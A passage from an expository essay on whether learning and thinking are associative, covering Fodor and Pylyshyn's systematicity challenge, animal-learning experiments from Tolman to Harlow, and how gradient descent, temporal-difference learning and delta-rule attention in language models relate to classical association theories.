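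Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation, and a network that only behaved well would not have satisfied them. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the difference with a language of only four sentences. Suppose they are "Ann sees Ann", "Ann sees Bob", "Bob sees Ann" and "Bob sees Bob". A mind could store them as a list and understand all four. But the list would not explain why everyone who speaks the language understands all four, since a list of three would be just as easy to store. A rule that allows either name on either side of the verb does explain it.

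Some connectionists deny that people are as systematic as Fodor and Pylyshyn thought. Most of the evidence for systematicity comes from language and introspection, and Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, admit that neither is available for animals or for babies who can't yet speak. According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that theories of sentence-like thought don't guarantee systematicity either. For example, a designer could write a grammar in which "Ann" may only come before the verb. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this but point out that such a grammar needs an extra restriction, so a systematic one is simpler.

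Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, proposed a way for networks to meet this demand. In a simple version, the network has a grid of units with a row for each person and a column for each role, "lover" and "loved". "John loves Mary" switches on John-as-lover and Mary-as-loved, while "Mary loves John" switches on the other two units. The patterns differ, and the active unit in each column identifies who has that role. Any network with this grid can represent both thoughts, but the systematicity comes from the grid, which Smolensky had to design. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already argued that such a network would only be the hardware on which a system of symbols runs.

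### Lake and Baroni's experiment

For decades, neural networks also failed tests of systematic behaviour. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, set out to show that a standard network could pass one with the right practice.

They first tested 25 people on an invented language. Some words stood for coloured circles, so "dax" might mean red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. Three other words were instructions. "Fep" meant repeating the previous colour three times, so "dax fep" was red, red, red. "Blicket" put one colour on both sides of another, so "wif blicket dax" was green, red, green. "Kiki" swapped what came before it with what came after it, so "dax kiki lug" was blue, red. The participants studied 14 examples and then had to interpret 10 new phrases, such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug", which means blue, green, red, green.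 One colour word appeared in the examples only by itself, never with an instruction.

The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, with about 1.4 million adjustable connection strengths, or weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each task the network received some examples and a new phrase, and the training procedure adjusted the weights to reduce the error in its answer. Because word meanings changed from task to task, memorising that "dax" is red did not help. The network had to get better at working out meanings from the examples and combining them. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. For the final test, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and used a grammar they had kept out of training.

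| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave one circle for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with the swapping word that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

These figures come from sampling the network's answers according to the probabilities it gave them. When Lake and Baroni took only the most probable answers, the best network got everything right. The resemblance between its errors and people's is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had deliberately mixed typical human errors into the training.

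Meta-learning also helped on standard tests. In one of them, a network learns the word "jump" in isolation and then has to follow instructions such as "jump around right twice". An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of these wrong, while one trained with meta-learning got 0.22% wrong. But the meta-learning network failed every time on tests that required new sentence structures or longer sequences than in training. Lake and Baroni concluded that their method works when the new task resembles the practice tasks.

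Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network was unreliable even on the invented language. They kept the examples the same and generated 100 other phrases. The network got 51 right however the words and colours were matched, and 25 wrong every time. On one phrase, its accuracy was 62% when the colour it had seen only in isolation was green but 16% when that colour was yellow, though the choice of colour should make no difference. In training, instruction words had produced between two and eight circles, and the network could not learn a word that meant repeating something nine times, or even once. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, but they didn't test any.

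Lake and Baroni showed that an ordinary network can learn much systematic behaviour through practice. They didn't show why human minds are systematic, although they suggest that children may also develop the skill through practice. If so, people would learn to think systematically, rather than doing so because of how thoughts are built.

### Current models and new combinations

In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a similar small network to combine changes to shapes on a grid in ways it had not seen. It did much better than two far larger models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, which newer models have since overtaken. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested models on questions with two steps, such as the birth year of a given book's author. Even when GPT-4o could answer both steps separately, it got the combined question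 wrong 49% of the time. For o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, the figure was 18%. They also looked inside a smaller model, as it worked, for signs of the middle step, such as the author's name. Sometimes they found it, but at other times the model went from the book to the year with no detectable trace of the author, which is more like a direct association.

More recent models still lose accuracy when given several tasks at once. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ten difficult science questions in one prompt. The model had answered each question correctly in all three attempts when asked it alone, but its accuracy dropped by about 7 percentage points when the questions were combined. Across the models and subjects studied, the reasoning spent on each question was typically proportional to k^−0.54,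 where k is the number of questions, so each of ten questions would get about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. This looks more like spending too little reasoning on each question than like an inability to combine ideas, especially since the questions were unrelated.

In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) think language models are still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. To address this, they put the model inside a program that keeps a long document out of the model's input. The model can then write code that passes short pieces of the document to copies of the model, so each copy gets a familiar kind of task. After training only on short tasks, this system could handle tasks between 2 and 64 times as long, while the model without the program improved less. As with Smolensky's grid, some of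 the ability to combine parts came from a structure that people designed.

Training can also supply some of it. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models trained by trial and error can extract reusable steps from worked solutions and recombine them in new problems. Practice on whole solutions worked better than practice on the separate steps.

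OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is strong evidence that neural networks can cope with unfamiliar structures. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. R&D World reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning. With that software, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It also invented an algebra-like shorthand for each game to record objects, rules and planned moves. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and they test the discovery of rules as much as the recombination of known parts. Still, by writing its own symbols to keep track of a new game, Astra did much of what Fodor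 and Pylyshyn thought a mind needed symbols to do.

### Order in action and language

The American psychologist Karl Lashley had raised a similar objection about behaviour in 1951. Many psychologists then explained skilled actions as chains in which the feeling of each movement triggers the next. Lashley pointed out that a pianist can play up to sixteen notes a second, which is too fast for the feeling of one keystroke to trigger another. The same elements also occur in many different orders. The sounds of "right" in reverse make "tire", so none of those sounds can have a fixed successor. In a slip of the tongue such as "our queer old dean" for "our dear old queen", the speaker uses a sound from the last word too early, so the end of the phrase must already have been active in the speaker's mind at the start.

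This is a convincing argument against simple chains, but association learning can produce sequences in other ways. The cue for each step can be the whole situation so far, including the goal, and not just the previous movement. In 2004 Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut trained a network that worked this way to make simulated cups of tea and coffee. It learned the sequences without being given a plan divided into parts, and when the researchers slightly disturbed its memory, it made mistakes like those of an absent-minded person. The network needed a memory of context, which a simple link between one movement and the next does not provide.

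Noam Chomsky attacked associative accounts of language in his 1959 review of *Verbal Behavior*, by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner had tried to explain speech the way he explained a rat pressing a bar, as a response that a stimulus brings on because of earlier rewards. Chomsky imagined people looking at a painting and saying "Dutch", "Clashes with the wallpaper" or "Hanging too low". Skinner could say that each remark was a response to a different property of the painting, but he could identify the property only after hearing the remark, so his explanation could not predict what anyone would say.

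Chomsky had also argued that the probability of one word following another cannot explain grammar. In his famous example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not, although English speakers had presumably never heard either. But in 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text, letting it group words that are used in similar ways, and it rated the first sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the second. Today's language models can handle far more grammar than that, but Millière (2024) notes in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning* that most of them are trained on vastly more words than any child encounters.

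Children's efficiency at learning words is harder for an associative theory to explain. They know about 6,000 words by the age of six. In an experiment by the psychologist Susan Carey, children were asked for "the chromium tray, not the red one". All of them picked the olive-coloured tray, and more than half later remembered what "chromium" meant. Children also learn nouns before verbs, even though their mothers use individual verbs more often than individual nouns. Neither finding fits a learner that just tallies what it hears. They could mean that children are born with expectations about words, or that they have already learned what words are usually like. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes networks that learned to pick up new words from one example after training on the amount of speech a child hears, but they needed training in that specific skill.

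### Learning without reward

Edward Tolman thought that rats in a maze learn where things are, and not just which way to turn. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik ran rats once a day through a maze with fourteen junctions. Some rats always found food at the end, some never did, and a third group found none until the eleventh day. The third group went down many blind alleys for the first ten days, but on the twelfth day, after a single reward, they made about as few errors as the rats that had always had food. They must have been learning the maze all along, which Thorndike's law of effect doesn't explain, because there had been no reward to stamp the learning in.

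The experiment refutes the idea that every association needs a reward, but not association learning in general. An animal can link two events even when neither matters to it. In 1939, W. J. Brogden repeatedly presented dogs with a bell and a light together, then taught them that the light signalled a shock. The dogs then reacted to the bell as well, although it had never come with a shock. Tolman's rats could have linked each part of the maze with the next in the same way, and used those links once the maze contained food.

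Tolman thought the rats had something richer, which he called a cognitive map. In another experiment, his rats learned a roundabout route to food. He then blocked the route and opened eighteen new paths that fanned out from it. About a third of the rats chose the path that led almost straight to where the food had been, more than chose any other. A chain of links between neighbouring places would not give them that direction. But there had been a lamp near the food, so the rats may have headed for that, and other researchers had trouble repeating the result.

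### Taste, sickness and shock

Pavlov assumed that any signal can be linked with any outcome. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while a light and a sound came on, and then made them ill with radiation. The rats later avoided the flavour but not the light and sound. When the punishment was an electric shock instead, the rats learned to fear the light and sound but not the flavour. Later experiments found that rats could link a taste with sickness that began up to 12 hours later. One experience may be enough for them to learn this, as it can be for people who get food poisoning.

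No choice of learning rates in the Rescorla–Wagner formula can produce Garcia's results, because a rate that made flavour easier to link to sickness would also make it easier to link to shock. The obvious fix is to give each pair of cue and outcome its own rate, high for taste with sickness and low for taste with shock. The rat would still learn by correcting its prediction errors, and evolution could have set the rates, since food is more likely than sound to make a rat sick.

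This repair makes the theory less appealing as an account of general ability. If evolution has to adjust the process for food, danger and so on, then part of an animal's intelligence comes from those adjustments. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, thinks a single way of learning can operate throughout the mind and still start with different biases in different areas. Researchers do not yet know how much of human learning depends on such biases.

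### Stored times and distances

The psychologist Randy Gallistel rejects association more completely than most critics. He argues that animals remember quantities, such as times and distances, and that the strength of a link is poorly suited to storing them. Suppose food always arrives ten seconds after a tone. An animal learns to expect it at about the tenth second. In the Rescorla–Wagner formula, a link strength of 50 could result from a few pairings with a large meal or many with a small one, and nobody could work out the ten-second delay from that number.

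Animals also seem to calculate with what they remember. A desert ant wanders in search of food and then runs straight home. If an experimenter moves it before it sets off, it runs the distance and direction that would have taken it home from its original position, and misses the nest. It has apparently been adding up its movements. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson (1998) let scrub jays hide peanuts and worms, which they prefer. Jays that had learned that worms go bad looked for the worms after 4 hours but for the peanuts after 124 hours. They had to remember what they had hidden, where and how long ago. Porot and Mandelbaum mention this kind of behaviour as possible evidence for sentence-like thought in animals without language, though they call the evidence controversial.

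Gallistel also disputes that learning is gradual. Average performance across many animals improves smoothly, but when he looked at individual animals, most switched abruptly from hardly responding to responding nearly as much as they ever would. The average hid these jumps because the animals switched at different times. Association could also produce abrupt switches, which weakens this evidence against it. An error-driven learner with a high learning rate closes most of the gap between its prediction and the outcome in a few trials, and a link could strengthen steadily but affect behaviour only after it passes a threshold.

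Associationists can also explain how links could store a time. A tone might set off a row of brain cells that fire one after another, a second apart. If food comes after ten seconds, the tenth cell is firing, so its link with food gets stronger. The delay is stored in which link is strong, not in how strong it is. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, and others have built models of conditioning that work roughly this way. A similar arrangement could store distances. Adding and subtracting them takes more machinery, but artificial networks have learned from their errors to track their own position as they move. Links can therefore do what Gallistel says they can't, but only within a system that has clocks and a way to combine quantities. It is unclear whether brains work like this or store numbers in some other way, such as in molecules inside cells, as Gallistel suspects.

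### What is left of the three claims

Predication, systematicity and Lashley's examples are much stronger objections to the claim that thinking is associative than to the claim that learning is. They show that thoughts and actions have a structure that a sequence of linked ideas lacks. Rothschild argues that the training of today's AI systems is largely associative but that what it produces is not, and the same could be true of people.

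Tolman's experiments with unrewarded rats refute only Thorndike's version of the claim about learning. Garcia's experiments with rats refute the version in which learning works the same way for every cue and outcome. Chomsky's objections to Skinner are mainly about thinking and speaking, but they also count against the claim about learning if children are born with part of their grammar. Gallistel's objection challenges that claim most directly, because he thinks the basic process of learning is recording facts and quantities, not adjusting links.

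None of the critics set out to test the claim about amount. If people surpass other animals because they can build structured thoughts, the claim is wrong about the difference between people and rats, but it might still be right about differences between one person and another, or between people and machines.

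## Are today's AI systems association learners?

In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons" why neural networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. Rothschild quotes him and considers this view no longer plausible, now that such networks write poetry and beat people at chess and Go. If these networks learn by association, then association learning can do much more than its critics believed. The networks clearly learn from their errors, but it is less clear that this kind of learning accounts for everything they can do.

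### Gradient descent and next-word prediction

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in those calculations. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. During training, a program compares each output with the right answer and uses a formula called a loss function to calculate how wrong the output was. The result is called the loss. The program then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This method is called gradient descent.

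Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, which starts at 3. For an input of 2 the right answer is 10, but the network outputs 6, so the error is 4. With the usual loss function for such problems, half the square of the error, gradient descent changes the weight by the learning rate times the error times the input. At a learning rate of 0.1, that is 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8, which raises the weight to 3.8 and the output to 7.6. The error falls to 2.4, then to 1.44 after another step. This update rule is the delta rule, the network counterpart of Rescorla and Wagner's formula for conditioning. In both, each change is proportional to the remaining error, so the network's steps shrink as its error does, and a rat learns less from each further shock.

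Modern networks have many layers of weights, and most weights affect the output only through later layers. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error.

A language model learns mostly by predicting text. Its developers split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. Suppose that after "The capital of France is" it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.1. If the text continues with "Paris", the training program raises the score for "Paris" in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and lowers the score for "Lyon" in proportion to 0.1. Once the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99, the increase is proportional to only 0.01. The network learns almost nothing from a word it already predicts, just as Kamin's rats learned almost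 nothing about the light when the noise already predicted the shock.

Developers then train the model further, partly by trial and error. In a common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the training program makes the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable. This is close to Thorndike's law of effect, except that the adjustment depends on how far an attempt's score is above or below the average.

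### Rothschild's argument

In supervised learning, a network learns from examples that come with the right answer, such as photographs that people have labelled "cat" or "not cat". Rothschild argues that this seemingly narrow method is at the core of language models, image generators and game-playing programs. In his view, these systems differ mainly in how much work it takes to produce the right answers.

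Getting the right answers to train a language model takes almost no work, because the next word is already in the text. Image generators need a cleverer method. In the most common type, called a diffusion model, developers add random noise to a picture and train the network to predict the noise. They know the right answer because they added the noise themselves. To make a new picture, the trained network starts with pure noise and removes it little by little.

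Games are harder. A chess program finds out only at the end whether it has won, and the result doesn't tell it which of its forty moves were good. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, deals with this by training the program to predict how well the game will turn out from each position. The program corrects each prediction using the next one, without waiting for the end:

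V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + V(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the predicted value of the current position, V(s′) is the predicted value of the next one, r is any reward received on the way, and α is the learning rate. (Most versions also count later rewards for slightly less.) For example, suppose that a game always passes through positions A, B and C and ends in a win worth 1. If the predictions all start at 0 and α is 0.5, they change as follows:

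| After game | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

In the first game, only C's value rises, because only C is followed by something better than the program predicted. In the second, B leads to C, which now has a value of 0.5, so B's value rises too. By the third game, A's value has also begun to rise. The single result at the end now provides a target for every move, and the program can use the values to choose between moves. This is much like the chaining by which gulls learn to open bags of crisps.

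The resemblance to animal learning is deliberate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marvin Minsky consulted B. F. Skinner in 1951 while building a machine with 40 artificial synapses that simulated rats in a maze. When the simulated rat reached its goal, the machine strengthened the connections it had just used. In 1994 Gerald Tesauro described a network that had taught itself to play backgammon at master level using temporal-difference learning. DeepMind's programs later learned dozens of Atari video games from the screen and the score, although each game took the equivalent of 38 days of play. By 2023, improved methods had reached human level on many of these games with less than two hours of play.

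Rothschild thinks this history supports associationism in two ways. First, the learning is gradual and driven by errors, as Rescorla and Wagner said it was in animals. Second, the same learning rule, gradient descent, works for text, pictures and games. Other theories also describe all learning in one way, for example as testing hypotheses against evidence, but researchers who use them have to supply new hypotheses for each new subject, which gradient descent doesn't require.

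One might object that the argument proves little, because any problem can be described as finding right answers. Rothschild replies that a description is useful only if networks can learn from it, and that sometimes they can't. His example is that networks trained on the movements of physical objects don't recover Newton's laws. The reply is convincing, because nobody could have known in advance that predicting the next word would teach a network to translate or summarise.

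He calls the resulting associationism "modest". AI systems show that error-driven learning is powerful enough to produce many of the abilities that people have. They don't show that people acquire those abilities in the same way, because AI systems train on far more data than any person encounters, and nobody has found their learning algorithms in a brain.

### Sutton's objection

Sutton doubts that any of this resembles natural learning. "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature," he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025. He pointed out that squirrels learn all about the world without going to school.

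Rothschild agrees that nature doesn't provide labelled examples, but thinks animals can make their own. An animal that predicts what it will see or feel next finds out a moment later whether it was right. The best evidence that brains use such prediction errors comes from dopamine, a chemical some brain cells use to signal to others. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from monkeys with the errors that temporal-difference learning predicts. At first the dopamine cells fired when a monkey unexpectedly got fruit juice. Once the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, the cells fired at the cue instead of the juice. If the juice then didn't come, they fired less than usual. The match is close, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, researchers still dispute the interpretation.

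Even if the interpretation is right, it answers only part of Sutton's objection. Dopamine seems to signal whether things went better or worse than expected, and Sutton believes in learning from such signals and helped to discover it. But the signal doesn't show what the monkey should have done, whereas at every step of training, a language model gets the word that a human writer chose. The closest natural equivalent would be an animal that learns by predicting what a more skilled animal will do next. People learn a lot from watching others, but squirrels probably learn most of what they know without doing so.

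### Keys, values and queries

Gradient descent forms associations during training. Many networks also form them during use, without changing their weights. Most language models are transformers, which use attention to find relevant information earlier in the text. The network turns each token into three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The query represents the information to look for in earlier tokens, the key is a label that later tokens' queries can match, and the value is the information the token supplies. In "Mary poured the milk and John drank it", for example, the query for "it" might closely match the key for "milk".

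Irie and Gershman (2025) describe this calculation in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*. The network compares the query with each key by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. A function called softmax exaggerates the differences between these scores and turns them into shares that add up to 1. The output is the average of all the values, weighted by their shares, so the value for "milk" would dominate. The link between a key and its value is an association in the plainest sense, because the key is a cue that brings up the value.

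Ordinary attention keeps every key and value separately, so its memory grows with the text, and doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, studied a cheaper kind. Without softmax, a network can add all the pairs together in one table of numbers, W, whose size never changes. To store value v under key k, it adds their product to the table:

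W ← W + vkᵀ

(The small T means that k is written as a row.) Schlag and colleagues showed that this is the same as a design that Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the three, had published in the early 1990s. They also saw its weakness, which is that it only ever adds. It strengthens a link at every pairing, like the oldest theories of association, and has no way to correct one. They replaced it with an error-driven rule:

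W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

Wk is the value that the memory currently returns for the key, so the bracket contains the error. β, between 0 and 1, is the share of the error to correct. In Rescorla and Wagner's terms, β is the learning rate, v is the outcome, and Wk is the total prediction from all the cues present. If k has a 1 for each cue present and a 0 for each cue absent, and all the cues are equally noticeable, the two rules are identical. Schlag and colleagues took their rule from engineering, where Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published it in 1960, twelve years before Rescorla and Wagner. The main difference is that in a rat experiment the experimenter chooses the cues and outcomes, whereas the network has learned in training to produce its own keys, values and learning rates.

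### Interference

Suppose each key is a pair of numbers, each value is a single number, and W = (3, 5). The key (1, 0) then returns 3 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 3, and the key (0, 1) returns 5. Now the network has to store the value 2 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), with β = 1. For this key, the memory currently returns 3 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.8, so the error is 2 − 5.8 = −3.8. The rule multiplies this error by the key and adds the result, (−2.28, −3.04), to W, which becomes (0.72, 1.96).

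| Key | Should return | Before | After the error-driven rule | After simple addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0.72 | 4.2 |
| (0, 1) | 5 | 5 | 1.96 | 6.6 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 5.8 | 2 | 7.8 |

The error-driven rule now returns the new value exactly, but gets both old values wrong. Simple addition gets all three wrong. When storing a new association changes the answers for old ones, it is called interference, and it happens because the keys overlap. Multiplying (1, 0) by (0.6, 0.8) gives an overlap of 0.6, so the first key's answer changes by 0.6 × −3.8 = −2.28. A smaller β would change the old answers less, but would also store less of the new value. At β = 0.5, the new key would return 3.9, halfway between its previous answer of 5.8 and the correct value of 2.

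Keys at right angles to each other, like the first two, don't overlap, so they don't interfere. But in two dimensions only two directions can be at right angles. In general, as Schlag and colleagues point out, a memory whose keys have d numbers can hold at most d associations without interference. In current models d is typically 128, according to *Muir* (2026), and a long document has many thousands of tokens. Networks still work because they have many such memories side by side, and because keys that overlap only slightly interfere only slightly. Overlap is also useful, because when two situations really are alike, what the network stores about one should change its answer for the other.

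Much of the recent work on these memories is about what to forget. Gated DeltaNet lets the whole memory fade a little before each correction, while Kimi Delta Attention fades some parts faster than others (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) lets the network control separately how much to erase and how much to write. In tests on models with 1.3 billion weights, this design had the best overall results of the five compared.

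Some of the largest open models now depend on this kind of memory. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announces a 2.8-trillion-weight model built on Kimi Delta Attention. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts it in 69 of the model's 93 text layers, and all 69 remain in the version Moonshot released in November. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, three-quarters of the layers use Gated DeltaNet, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). Removing those layers raised the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly it predicts text, more than 35,000-fold. Removing the ordinary attention layers raised it about 82-fold, though there are only a third as many of them. The ordinary layers are still necessary, because designs that used them for only one layer in eight were worse at recalling details, as one would expect if the error-driven memories overwrite some of what they store.

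### Whole networks as associative memory

Ordinary attention, with softmax, is also related to an older theory of memory. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and, given a damaged or partial one, retrieves the stored pattern most like it. In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020), Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues developed a version that works with continuous numbers and can store many more patterns. Its formula for retrieving a stored pattern from a partial one is the same as the formula for attention. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) adds that attention matches only a simplified case of these networks, and uses the fuller case to design a new kind of attention.

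*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest. It defines an associative memory as anything that maps a set of keys to a set of values, and argues that every part of a network is one, including the process that trains it. When backpropagation corrects a layer, it changes the weights by the layer's error times its input. This has the same form as storing a value under a key, with the input as the key and the error as the value. On this view, a layer in training memorises how surprising each input was. Many training methods also keep a running record of recent adjustments, which the paper treats as another associative memory.

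The parts of a network then differ mainly in how often they change. Attention changes with every token and loses everything when the text ends. A transformer's other layers, which hold most of its general knowledge, never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues compare language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their lives before an injury but can't form new long-term memories. Their model, Hope, has layers that change at several speeds between these extremes. *VisionHOPE* (2026) applies the design to images, with memories that help set their own learning targets.

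The obvious alternative is to keep training the whole network on new material, but that often makes it much worse at what it could do before. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it is interference on a larger scale. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid it by giving the model periods of "sleep". During sleep, the model copies what it has recently learned from fast-changing layers into newly added weights in slower ones, then practises on examples it has generated itself.

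Nested learning is a useful way to design networks, but it is weak evidence that they are association learners in any interesting sense. Under its definition, a multiplication table is an associative memory, because it maps pairs of numbers to their products. So is a program that maps the premises of an argument to a valid conclusion. Because the definition covers logic as well as habit, we can't tell which one a network is using from the fact that it fits. The match between the error-driven memory rule and Rescorla and Wagner's formula is more informative, because that rule makes specific predictions about what a memory will learn and forget.

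### Architecture, search and reasoning

The best reason to doubt that today's AI systems are simply association learners is that people design so much of them. For example, designers often build image-recognition networks to apply the same weights to every small area of a picture, so the network doesn't learn to do this, and whatever it learns about an edge in one corner holds everywhere else. Attention and the step-by-step removal of noise in image generators are also designed structures. Rothschild accepts that classical associationists never imagined anything like these structures, and concludes that error-driven learning is one component of a larger system.

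Some systems also search. AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, but combined them with a traditional program that explored possible continuations before each move. Its designers had also built in the rules of Go. In a March 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a decisive move, now known as move 37, that no human player would have considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes such moves largely to the search.

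Other programs learn the rules for themselves. In one Atari system, a network learned to predict a game's next frames and the rewards for each action, and the program then practised in this simulated game. According to the encyclopedia, this kind of learning is the hardest to describe as association, because a working model of a game is much more than a collection of linked pairs. But the network still acquired the model by correcting its errors, so the example counts against the claim about thinking but not against the claim about learning.

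Step-by-step reasoning raises the same issue, because a language model working through a long problem doesn't seem to be doing anything like conditioning. Rothschild replies that people who make this objection are confusing training, which he considers associative, with inference, the use of the trained network. Rescorla made a similar point about animals in 1988, when he complained that psychologists knew much more about what an animal learns from conditioning than about how it turns that learning into behaviour.

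Each token a language model produces depends on the whole text so far, through dozens of layers of calculation that might follow an association or carry out a real inference. An associationist could argue that the model's reasoning is just one thing leading to another, since each token comes from the tokens before it, but that would be so in either case. Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs of both association and inference in the same model when they tested it with two-step questions. Attention also compares queries with keys by the same procedure whatever they represent. This makes it more like a rule of logic than like the link between salt and pepper, although it responds to similarity rather than logical form.

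Irie and Gershman report that transformers with the simple additive memory perform much worse in practice than those with ordinary attention. Both kinds learn by gradient descent, so the gap comes from how they store and retrieve what they have read. A better memory can therefore make a network more capable with the same learning process, so capability doesn't depend only on the amount of association.

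## Can an association learner learn how to learn?

In 1949 the American psychologist Harry Harlow described monkeys that had become better at learning. He showed each monkey two unfamiliar objects, one covering a piece of food and the other an empty well, and let it move one of them. He then put the same two objects back, often with their positions swapped but always with the food under the same object, and let the monkey choose again. After several trials he brought out two new objects and the monkey had to start over. Each monkey went through 344 such problems.

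On the first trial of each problem, a monkey could only guess, but the result revealed the answer. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that the monkeys were right on the second trial 52% of the time in the first eight problems and more than 90% of the time in the last 112. Getting used to the apparatus is not enough to explain this improvement, because monkeys in such experiments usually get plenty of practice at moving objects for food beforehand. The answer to one problem also didn't reveal the answer to the next.

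In effect the monkeys had learned to choose an object again if it had food under it, and to choose the other one if it didn't. Harlow's student Marvin Levine called this rule "win-stay, lose-shift", and Harlow called the ability a learning set. Thomas (2019) points out in *Learning to Learn* that the idea that practice makes a better learner was not new. Seven years before Harlow, Gregory Bateson had drawn hypothetical graphs that look remarkably like Harlow's real ones. But Harlow had data, and he thought they were evidence against treating the mind as a sum of separate links. In his view a trained monkey had a general ability to solve problems of this kind, rather than 344 habits.

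### Rules or expectations

Later experiments with monkeys are hard to reconcile with Thorndike's law of effect. If reward strengthens whatever the animal just did, a monkey should find it easy to repeat a rewarded choice and hard to abandon one. But experimenters trained monkeys to leave an object that had just yielded food, or to stay with one that had not. Of the four possible rules, "win-stay", or choosing the object that had just yielded food, was by far the hardest to learn. A marble under the object also worked as well as food for signalling which object to choose next, so the monkeys seem to have used the outcome as information.

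Medin nevertheless proposed an explanation without any abstract rule. In his theory, a monkey looks over its options, the two objects and the left and right positions, and chooses the one from which it expects the most reward. Over many problems, it has been rewarded for moving objects but not for favouring one side. New objects resemble old ones, so the monkey starts each problem expecting a lot from both objects and little from either side. It therefore attends to the objects, and one result is enough to make it expect more from one than the other. A computer simulation of this theory improved in much the same way as real monkeys and made similar errors. Medin concluded that a monkey "does not so much learn how to learn as learn what to expect".

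Some of the evidence favours this more modest view. In a reversal problem, the experimenter moves the food to the other object partway through. "Win-stay, lose-shift" solves these problems too, so a monkey that had grasped the rule should master them at once. Practice with ordinary problems helps monkeys with reversals, but they are still far from mastering them at once. Chimpanzees did better in the opposite direction. After repeated reversals of a single problem, they immediately learned about new objects efficiently. Harlow's monkeys had certainly learned to learn faster, but they may not have known the rule that describes what they did.

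For a while, learning sets also looked like a way to rank species. In one comparison, a rhesus monkey reached 85% correct on the second trial after 400 problems, while a rat and a squirrel reached only 60% after 1,800. But the problems were visual, and monkeys see much better than rats. When Bailey and Thomas (1998) used scented ping-pong balls, three rats averaged 87% on the second trial after only 15 to 30 problems. The correct ball was always the one that smelled different from the other two. The rats had learned how to learn which smell to follow, but they hadn't learned this rule, since they did no better than chance on the first trial of each new problem.

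### A slow loop and a fast one

AI researchers usually describe meta-learning, or learning how to learn, as two nested loops. The slow outer loop runs over many tasks and adjusts a network's weights a little at a time. The fast inner loop runs within a single task and learns what is specific to that task. In Harlow's experiment, the slow loop took hundreds of problems, and the fast loop eventually needed only one trial.

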